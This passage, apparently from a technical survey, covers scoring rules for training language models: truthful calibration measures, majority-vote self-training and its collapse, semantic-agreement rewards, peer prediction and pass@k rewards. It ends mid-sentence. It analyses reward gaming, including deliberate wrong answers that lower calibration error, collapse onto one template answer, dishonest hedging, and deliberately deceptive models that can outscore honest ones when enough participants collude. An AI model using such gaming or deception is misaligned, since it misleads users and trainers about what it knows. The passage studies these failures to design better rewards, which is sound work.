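*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can remove this gain entirely when forecasts come one after another, even if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of ten fair coin flips, then forecasts ten events that are certain to happen. About one time in a thousand, all ten flips land tails. If she then honestly switches to 100% for the certain events, she looks badly miscalibrated because none of her 50% forecasts came true. If she keeps saying 50%, she looks perfectly calibrated because half of the twenty events happen. With long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must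 give the dishonest record a lower error than the honest one. This argument covers measures that ignore the order of events, and a longer proof covers the rest.

Since such histories are rare, the incentive can be very small. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling noise from the calibration error, count any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance covers nearly all of an honest forecaster's noise, so she can gain almost nothing by correcting it. The Brier term guarantees that her expected penalty exceeds the lowest possible one by only a small fraction, which falls almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

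For people who act on forecasts, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* introduces *step calibration error*. For forecasts q and outcomes y, it is

$$\sup_{\alpha}\Bigl\lvert\sum_{t:\,q_t\le\alpha}(y_t-q_t)\Bigr\rvert ,$$

which is the largest total error among all forecasts at or below some threshold α. This penalizes hedging directly. Announcing 40% on 1,000 days with a 25% chance of rain builds up a total error of about 150, while honest reports typically leave a random error of about 14. Subsampling again protects against corrections of earlier errors. When the events are independent, an honest forecaster's error under the subsampled version is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one.

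Without independence, no complete measure that protects every decision-maker can be even approximately truthful. Decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect. If small random noise perturbs the true probabilities, subsampled step calibration becomes approximately truthful again.

### The averaged two-bin error

Exact truthfulness is possible when all reports come before any outcome, as when a model answers a batch of questions and a grader marks them afterwards. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB). The scorer picks a boundary b at random between 0 and 1 and splits the reports into those below b and those at or above it. In each bin, the scorer adds up the gaps between reports and outcomes and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all boundaries:

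$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac1{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<b}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\frac1{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge b}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

The proof of truthfulness uses the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. If event t has true probability p_t, the expected square in a bin B is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t).$$

Every event belongs to exactly one bin, so the variance terms add up to the same total wherever the boundary lies. Therefore

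$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(r,y)]=\mathrm{ATB}(r,p)+\frac1{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^T p_t(1-p_t).$$

The reports affect only the first term on the right, which can't be negative and is zero when every report is honest.

A standard squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of reports in the bin, which makes it untruthful. With k equally full bins, the noise term is k times as large as with a single bin, so a forecaster can lower it by moving all her reports into one bin. ATB doesn't divide by the number of reports in each bin, so merging bins doesn't reduce the noise.

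Two events with true probabilities of 25% and 75% show the difference:

| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected ATB, these two events | Expected ATB, two events picked at random from a large, even mix of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Always 50% | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.125 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) favors the constant report over the honest one. Averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) scores them equally when the set contains exactly one event of each kind, because the constant report's two misstatements cancel. The misstatements don't cancel if both events are of the same kind, which can happen in a random pair. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the only best policy under ATB when the events come from a random sample.

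For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by T. ATB therefore also measures resolution, but the reward for resolution shrinks as the batch grows. In batches of 100 questions chosen at random from an even mix of the 90% and 50% kinds, honest reports have an expected ATB of 0.0017 and constant 70% reports 0.0021. This difference of 0.0004 varies by about 0.002 from batch to batch, so a trainer would need many batches to detect it. The same reports differ by 0.04 in average Brier score, and that difference varies by only about 0.017. A developer can use ATB to check whether a model is calibrated, but the Brier score is a much clearer signal for training a model to make informative forecasts.

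Lu and colleagues extend the variance argument to questions with several possible answers by scoring the probability the classifier gives to each answer. In their image experiment, the rank correlation between this measure and the share of misclassified images was 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with five, so the ranking depended little on the number of bins.

### When the model chooses its own answers

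The proof for ATB treats the true probabilities as fixed, but a model that writes its own answers can change them. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct contributes a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, before the division by T². A nonsense answer at zero confidence contributes nothing, because it is certain to be wrong and its stated confidence is accurate. If the model answers every question this way, its ATB is zero, the best possible value. ATB therefore doesn't deter the deliberate errors that Tan and colleagues saw in training on the Brier score alone.

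Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in measures that check only a classifier's top answer. In their example, a classifier chooses among ten labels, three of which have true probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If it honestly reports the most likely label at 50%, its expected error is 0.25/n for n samples. If it instead gives every label a probability of 10%, a tie-breaking rule can select the label whose true probability is 10%. The prediction for that label is then calibrated, and the expected error falls to 0.09/n.

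Their correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n. If q_i is the true probability that the chosen answer to question i is right and c_i is the stated confidence, n² times the expected error becomes

$$\sum_B\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(c_i-q_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i=1}^n(1-q_i^2).$$

The first sum is zero when the model states honest confidences, and the second is smallest when it always picks its most likely answer, so honest answers with honest confidences give the lowest expected error. For a calibrated model, n times the expected error equals the average of 1 − correctness + squared error, which is one minus the RLCR reward. Like RLCR, the correction gives wrong answers the smallest safe weight, below which some deliberate errors would become advantageous.

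The guarantee applies only to the lowest possible error, and a model in training can be far from it. Suppose a model answers all 75 questions correctly but always states 80% confidence. Its corrected error is 0.04. If it can't yet change its stated confidence, it can still lower the error to about 0.003 by getting 15 answers wrong on purpose. Its accuracy then matches its confidence, and the penalty for wrong answers is only 0.2/75. The same change lowers the average RLCR reward, which scores each answer separately, from 0.96 to 0.64. Both scores are best when the model is honest, but only the per-item reward discourages deliberate wrong answers here.

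### Calibration and coverage within subgroups

Measuring calibration within subgroups limits how much a model can offset overconfidence on some answers with underconfidence on others. Suppose a model always states 80% and is right on 95% of medical questions and 65% of legal ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE within each subject is 0.15. *Multicalibration* requires calibration in many subgroups at once. These may overlap, so a question about French tax law can count under law, taxes and France. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* compares multicalibration to subsampling, since both check the same forecasts on many subsets.

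The smaller the subgroups, the closer the score is to per-item scoring. Suppose the scorer adds up the gaps in each subgroup, squares each total, sums the squares and divides by T². The score is then the square of the average gap if all answers are in one group, and the average Brier score divided by T if each answer has its own group. ECE uses absolute values instead of squares, so with one answer per group it equals the average absolute error, which rewards claims of certainty.

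Hartline and colleagues point out that if the scorer assigns questions to groups in advance, squared errors are truthful even with the usual division by group size, because the forecaster can't move questions between groups. This protection again assumes that the model can't affect the outcomes. A model that gives only wrong answers at zero confidence is perfectly calibrated in every subgroup. A model can still replace its individual confidences within a subgroup with their average.

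Small subgroups also require much more data. In a group of m answers with about 50% accuracy, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of about 50/√m percentage points. To detect a 5-point gap at two standard deviations, the scorer needs about 400 answers. Testing ten confidence levels takes about 4,000 answers for the whole set, but 80,000 if the scorer tests 20 subjects separately. Overlapping subgroups can share answers, so the smallest one determines the total. If it makes up 1% of the questions, the scorer needs 400,000 answers overall to get 4,000 from it. With 200 combinations of subject and confidence level, even a perfectly calibrated model will seem to fail this test in about nine by chance.

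The same tradeoff appears when a model returns a set of candidate answers instead of one answer with a confidence. *Conformal prediction* can produce sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A developer takes 99 questions with known answers and records how implausible the model rates each right answer. The cutoff is the 90th smallest of these ratings, and the set for a new question includes every candidate rated at or below it. The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 99, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate.

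This 90% is an average over questions. A model meets it if its sets contain the right answer for 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. *Conditional coverage* asks for 90% within each subgroup or, ideally, for every individual question. A developer can guarantee 90% coverage for each subject by computing a separate cutoff from that subject's questions. That takes at least nine questions with known answers per subject, because with fewer the set has to include every candidate. With 100, actual coverage typically varies by about 3 points, depending on which questions are in the sample. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 900 per subject, or 18,000 for 20 subjects. Guaranteeing 90% for every individual question requires either assumptions about how similar questions behave or sets so large that they are nearly useless, however large the sample.

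A model can also meet a coverage target without any knowledge of the answers. A model that returns every candidate 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage in every subgroup. A score for such sets must therefore also account for their size.

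## Scoring answers by their agreement with each other

To measure calibration, a scorer has to know which answers are right. If nobody has marked the answers, a trainer can still ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Agreement often suggests that an answer is right, because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

### The majority vote as an answer key

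*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on unlabeled questions, including the test questions themselves. For each question, the trainer samples a group of responses and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The trainer then updates the model on these rewards with a standard method such as GRPO.

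Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. In a group of 64 responses, the right answer will almost always be the most common, so training that rewards the most common answer can raise its share from 40% toward 100%. If the other 60% all went to a single wrong answer, training would reinforce that answer instead, and the right one would disappear.

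The gains can be large. A conference poster by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues reports that accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. According to *TTRL*, trained models even beat their starting model's majority vote. But the method needs a model that already suits the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), one model gained 21.3 points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 points on SynLogic, a set of logic problems, where it finished at 1.8%. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, likewise observes that on complex problems the right answer is often in the minority.

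### Collapse onto a single answer

A model can also agree with itself by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that this happened with longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, took the vote among 32 responses to each question, and tested the model on competition problems outside the training data.

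At its peak, accuracy was about double that of the starting model. On two of the training sets, the peak matched training with the real answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the peak was 75% of what training with the real answers achieved. Accuracy there peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, and it earned nearly the maximum reward because its responses always agreed.

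Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stopping early.* Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so marking 1% of the training problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
- *Freezing the votes.* They took the majority answers of the original model once and trained on those throughout. Training became much more stable and performed about as well.
- *Using easier problems.* They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's votes were most lopsided, which requires no answer key. The model kept improving through three passes over these problems.

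Freezing the votes turns an aggregate score into a per-item score with a fixed answer key. Some of the answers in the key are wrong, but the policy can no longer change them.

Training on a small set of questions also seems to prevent collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon settled on one answer for nearly every problem. A group of responses that all agree provides no training signal, so the model stopped changing before it could drift toward giving the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds that early success is followed by collapse, and that small data sets prevent the collapse.

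### Majorities that are wrong from the start

Even without a general collapse, a model can get worse on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how three small models did on each problem during training. Before training, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems. On 21.6%, they could find the right answer at first but did so less often after training. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

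Average accuracy can hide these losses. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse on 53.8% of the problems, because gains on the rest outweighed the losses. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the problems. On the problems that Llama ended up failing, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues found that once a wrong answer had become the most common, the right answer rarely regained the lead.

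They use the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no answer key. It rises while the majority shifts between answers and falls once one answer dominates. Their method gives less weight to problems with unstable votes, gives frequent minority answers a small reward, and often skips problems whose vote was contested but has since settled. On the 2025 AIME problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 15.6% to 24.1%.

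*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes why the answer that is most common early on comes to dominate. In the simplest version of the reward, a response's reward is the share of the other responses that agree with it. On average, this share equals the policy's probability of giving that answer, so the most common answer gets the highest reward and becomes more common. This average reward is the derivative, with respect to the answer's probability, of half the chance that two responses agree. That chance is highest when the policy always gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

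Trainers can add a term that pushes the policy to spread its answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate the effect of a term that favors an even spread. With ten possible answers, the policy still converges on one if the term's strength is below 0.1, and it gives all ten equally often if the strength is above about 0.28. In between, the result depends on where the policy starts. Because the term treats all answers alike, it can keep a right answer among the samples but can't lift it above a more common wrong one. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single response.

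Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by small groups of samples from bias in the majority itself, and note that this bias generally can't be detected without outside supervision.

A model that commits to its most common answer is still honest in the narrow sense. But if it was 60% sure of that answer before training and gives it every time afterwards, the agreement among its answers no longer shows how sure it is.

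### Rewarding right answers for agreeing and wrong ones for scattering

A real answer key doesn't prevent this loss of information. A reward for correctness gives every wrong response 0, whether or not it matches the others, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model trained this way who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The correct answer is Justice Harlan, but the model answered "George Carlin" all 16 times.

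Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains a model so that its agreement with itself indicates whether it is right. They avoid stated confidences because these can vary between responses that give the same answer. Instead, they sample 16 responses, have a judge model group those with the same meaning, and compute

$$\text{confidence}=\exp\Bigl(\sum_m s_m\ln s_m\Bigr),$$

where s_m is the share of responses in group m. This is 1 if all the responses agree and 1/k if they split evenly into k groups. If 15 agree and one differs, it is 0.79.

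During training, the model gives eight responses to each question. Let a be the share of the other seven that agree with a given response, and let λ be a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 as training proceeds. A right response earns 1 + λa, so it earns more when more of the others agree with it. A wrong one earns λ(1 − a), which is higher when fewer agree.

Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs. They tested the models on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets. AUROC is the chance that a question the model mostly gets right has higher confidence than one it mostly gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rewarding Doubt scores only the stated confidence, using a logarithmic rule.

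| Method | ECE, Llama | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.777 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.805 |

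CSR had the lowest calibration error and the highest AUROC for every model. Its average accuracy was within 0.02 of that achieved by training for correctness alone. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's accuracy was 27.0% with CSR, compared with 30.8% when trained for correctness alone and 18.8% before training.

The comparison with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness, isn't quite even. RLCR was trained with supporting paragraphs but had to answer without them, and its confidence came from one response instead of 16. When Yu and colleagues gave every method the paragraphs in a separate test with Qwen, CSR still had the lowest average calibration error, but by a small margin, at 0.085 compared with 0.094 for correctness only and 0.101 for RLCR.

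After training with Rewarding Doubt, which scores confidence alone, Mistral declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions. This scoring may again have encouraged a model not to answer.

### When the only right response earns the least

CSR needs to reward correctness as well as agreement. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama without the correctness reward, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 0.19 to about 0.03 within 2,000 training examples. AUROC swung between 0.84 and 0.99 because so few right answers remained to compute it from.

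They explain this with a group of one right response and seven wrong ones that all differ. The right response agrees with none of the others, so its agreement reward is 0. Each wrong response is rewarded for disagreeing, and it disagrees with all the others, so its reward is 1. Training therefore makes the only right answer less likely. Even if the seven wrong responses were identical, each would still differ from the right one and get 1/7, so a lone right response always gets the lowest reward.

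Adding the reward for correctness can reverse this order, depending on the weight. The table lists the rewards for a group of eight responses in which the wrong ones all differ from each other, with the right response's reward first.

| Right responses in the group | Agreement reward alone | Full reward, λ = 0.8 | Full reward, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 1.00 and 1.20 |
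| 2 | 0.14 and 1 | 1.11 and 0.80 | 1.17 and 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.43 and 1 | 1.34 and 0.80 | 1.51 and 1.20 |

Yu and colleagues started the weight below 1 because isolated right responses are most common early in training. But the weight was above 1 for the second half of the run, and the three models finished with only 24% to 30% accuracy on HotpotQA. The late reward therefore probably favored wrong answers over right ones in some groups. Accuracy didn't collapse in those runs, but the same weights lowered it with the larger Qwen3-14B, and Yu and colleagues reduced the weights to between 0.5 and 0.7.

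### Revealed or manufactured uncertainty

There is good evidence that the scatter carries information. The answer key affects only the training questions, yet agreement also became a better guide to correctness on three sets of questions that the models had not trained on. A model that scattered its answers arbitrarily couldn't achieve that, so it must have some indication, before it answers a new question, of whether it is likely to be right. Yu and colleagues found similar gains when they measured confidence in four other ways, but all four use the same samples, so they don't show whether the scatter matches what the model believes.

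The reward itself, however, partly determines how much the answers scatter. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives that guess half the time. With λ = 0.8, the guess earns 1.4 if right and 0.4 if wrong, or 0.70 on average, while an invented answer that matches no other response earns 0.80. Training therefore makes the best guess rarer until its share is about 19%, where the two rewards are equal. With λ of 1 or more, the guess keeps earning less than an invented answer until it disappears.

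If the best guess instead has a 70% chance of being right, it earns more reward than an invented answer at any share when λ = 0.8, so training pushes its share toward 100%. A fully trained model would then always give the same answer, even though it believes that answer is only 70% likely to be right. This happens because the agreement reward equals one minus the absolute gap between agreement and correctness, and scoring by absolute error favors claims of certainty. The tested models stopped well short of this extreme, so their calibration improved.

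The question about the quotation shows the same effect. Before training, Llama answered "George Carlin" in 10 of 16 responses. After CSR, it did so in 5, and it also named Lillian Hellman, Alfred Alvarez and others. Its confidence fell from 0.35 to 0.11, which is a useful warning because every answer was wrong. But the other 11 responses were dishonest by the definition of an honest report, because they differed from the model's most likely answer before training.

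Someone who sees all 16 responses gets a better warning than before, but someone who sees only one gets a plain answer, such as "Alfred Alvarez", with no sign of doubt. Llama also admitted ignorance less often. It refused to answer in 12.6% of HotpotQA responses before training, 5.3% after training for correctness and 0.1% after CSR. A trainer could instead leave the answers as they are and teach the model to state how much its samples agree, which would reveal the existing uncertainty without adding to it. Yu and colleagues cite two methods that do this.

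### When agreement rewards the truth

Economists have studied how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Suppose Ann and Ben try the same products and report whether they like each one. Both like 68% of the products and both dislike 8%. Ann alone likes 12%, and Ben alone likes another 12%, so each likes 80% overall.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because it can reward dishonest answers. Suppose two raters, Ann and Ben, review the same product, and Ann dislikes it. Because most products are popular, there is still a 60% chance that Ben likes it, so Ann does better by saying that she likes it.

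In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called the *peer-prediction method*. The buyer of the reviews turns Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The forecast is an 85% chance that Ben likes the product if Ann reports liking it, and 60% if she reports disliking it. These forecasts match her own beliefs in each case, so honesty gives her the best expected score if Ben is also honest. Under the Brier score, if she dislikes the product, her expected penalty is 0.24 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to like it.

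Honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither reviewer gains by being the only one to change strategy. But another equilibrium is uninformative: both reviewers say "like" without trying the product. If Ben always says "like", Ann's penalty is only 0.02 with the 85% forecast and 0.16 with the 60% forecast, so she says "like" too. Each then receives a penalty of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 if both were honest.

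Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this problem in 2013 for yes-or-no questions by paying for agreement on a shared question and subtracting agreement on unrelated ones. Ann and Ben agree on 76% of shared products when both are honest. Ann's report on one product matches Ben's report on another 68% of the time, because both like most products, so the difference is 0.08.

| What both reviewers do | Paid for agreement | Brier penalty (Miller and colleagues) | Agreement minus agreement on unrelated products |
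|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Always say "like" | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |

Ann now also has a reason to be honest when she is in the minority. If she dislikes a product, saying so earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average, because Ben dislikes 40% of the products she dislikes but only 20% of products in general. Saying "like" earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. However, the two reviewers would earn the same 0.08 as they do by being honest if both always reported the opposite of what they thought.

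The buyer in the 2005 method has to know the 85% and the 60% in advance. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) avoids this by asking each respondent to answer and to predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and the predictions earn a separate score for accuracy. Suppose 30% of a large crowd say they dislike a product and 70% say they like it. Those who dislike it predict that 40% will say so, and those who like it predict 15%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 20%. "Dislike" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.4, while "like" scores about −0.1. So a minority answer can outscore the majority answer, which is impossible in a vote. Honesty is an equilibrium if the crowd is large and its members start from the same prior beliefs.

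The template answer that Shafayat and colleagues observed is the language-model version of always saying "like". Subtracting agreement across questions would remove its reward, since the collapsed model's answers agree as often on different questions as on the same one. The subtraction wouldn't help when a model repeats a wrong answer specific to each question. Ann and Ben's agreement is informative because each tried the product separately, but samples from one policy draw on the same knowledge and misconceptions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of the truth.

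### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to several language models that answer the same question. A small additional model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

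$$\ln P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Here the source is the participant earning the reward, and the target is the participant whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction, such as a universal template, earns 0. The scoring covers the full written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, not just the final answer.

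If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts. Neither result rules out that participants could gain by deceiving together.

In their training experiment, they first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers meant to mislead. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, without an answer key, to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The scores came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

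Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction detects deception better when the participant models are much larger than the expert model. They reason that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The pattern has exceptions. In pairings of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The best result came with an expert larger than the participants.

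The scores are also only loosely related to correctness. For single answers, the correlation was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. When Qiu and colleagues compared averages across subjects, the correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

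The method can also fail when at least half of the participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

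## Scoring the best of k attempts

When a program can check a model's answers, one right answer among several attempts is enough, whereas agreement between answers is useful when nobody can check them. For example, software tests show which of ten programs works, and a proof checker shows which of ten proofs is valid. Researchers therefore often evaluate models by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. Some also train models to maximize it, which changes the answers a model gives when it is unsure.

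### Turning pass@k into a reward

If each attempt is right with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The score and its slope are therefore

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The slope gives the value of a small improvement on a question. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more right attempt changes the result. Compared with plain accuracy, scoring with k = 8 makes a small improvement worth about 7.5 times as much when the model succeeds 1% of the time, one sixteenth as much at 50%, and almost nothing at 99%.

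To estimate pass@k, a trainer needs at least k responses. Suppose a model gives 16 responses and 4 are right. Putting p = 0.25 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@8 of 0.90, but this method underestimates pass@k on average because the formula is concave in p. The standard estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of 8 responses that contain at least one right response. Of the 12,870 sets, 495 contain none, so the estimate is 0.96.

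Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, use the same counting to reward individual responses. In their simplest version, a wrong response gets some credit when its sets contain right ones. It never gets more than a right response, although under *Poly-EPO* it can. For training, they instead use leave-one-out contributions, averaged over all possible sets. A wrong response then gets nothing, and a right one gets more if the others in its sets tend to fail.

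In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) start from GRPO instead. They give each set of k responses the reward of its best member, rescale these rewards as GRPO does, and pass them on to the members. They also derive a formula for the average over all possible sets, so the trainer doesn't have to form any. The table compares the rewards for eight responses to one question when k = 4, with the reward for a correct response listed first.

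| Right responses | GRPO | Walder and Karkhanis | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.50 and 0 | 1.00 and −0.14 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 and −0.58 | 0.29 and 0 | 0.52 and −0.17 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0.06 and 0 | 0.12 and −0.12 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When six responses are right, every set of four contains a right one, so neither pass@k method rewards further improvement on that question, but GRPO still does. The two pass@k methods also maximize slightly different quantities. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that the method of Chen and colleagues maximizes a multiple of arcsin √(pass@k) instead of pass@k itself, because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

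Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models with 16 responses per question. For mathematics, they used MATH, a set of competition problems. For coding, they rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, and scored each set of programs by its best one. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with training for pass@8 on questions the models had not seen.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for k = 1 | Pass@1, trained for k = 8 | Pass@8, trained for k = 1 | Pass@8, trained for k = 8 |
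|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Training for pass@8 raised pass@8 by 4 to 10 points in all four cases, and lowered single-answer accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest loss is only about twice its standard error, but accuracy fell in all four cases, and in each the loss grew steadily as the k used in training rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

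### The cost of covering both answers

The earlier example with two candidate answers shows why accuracy might fall. A model considers A right with probability 0.6 and B right with probability 0.4, and it answers A with probability q. At least one of its k attempts is right with probability

$$0.6\bigl(1-(1-q)^k\bigr)+0.4\bigl(1-q^k\bigr).$$

For k of 2 or more, setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

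As k grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the best policy approaches an even split.

| Attempts scored together | Best share of A | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The share of dishonest answers rises from 40% under pass@2 to 49% under pass@10. The model's belief does not change, but its answers barely reflect it.

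The effect is larger when the model assigns a high probability to one answer. If it gives A a 90% chance of being correct, always answering A would be right 90% of the time. The best policy for pass@10 answers A only 56% of the time, which lowers single-answer accuracy to 55%. Pass@10 does not penalize the wrong answers as long as one of the ten is right.

Someone without a checker could try to recover the better answer by sampling many responses and taking the most common one. In the 60/40 case, A wins a vote among 101 responses about 98% of the time after training for pass@2, but only about 59% of the time under the best policy for pass@10.

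These figures describe the best possible policies, and training may stop well before reaching them. In the 60/40 case, a policy that answers A 60% of the time already has a pass@10 of 0.998, so moving to 51% gains less than 0.002. A policy that always answers A has a pass@10 of only 0.60, so the incentive to move away from it is far stronger.

### Sampling frequencies as stated beliefs

Under pass@2, the best share of A equals the model's belief in A. The probability that both attempts fail is

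$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2,$$

which is the expected Brier penalty for stating that A has probability q. Pass@2 therefore works as a proper scoring rule here, with the policy's sampling frequency as the stated probability.

With three answers, the best frequencies for pass@2 no longer match the model's probabilities. If the model believes the answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best frequencies are about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, so the least likely answer almost disappears. To make matching optimal, a quadratic score for three answers must also penalize the squared probability on each wrong answer, which pass@2 does not do. With only two answers, that extra penalty equals the one pass@2 already applies, so leaving it out does not change the best frequencies.

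Maximizing the average of ln p makes frequencies match beliefs for any number of answers, because the logarithmic score is proper. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that this objective is a weighted sum of pass@k over every k. They start from the series

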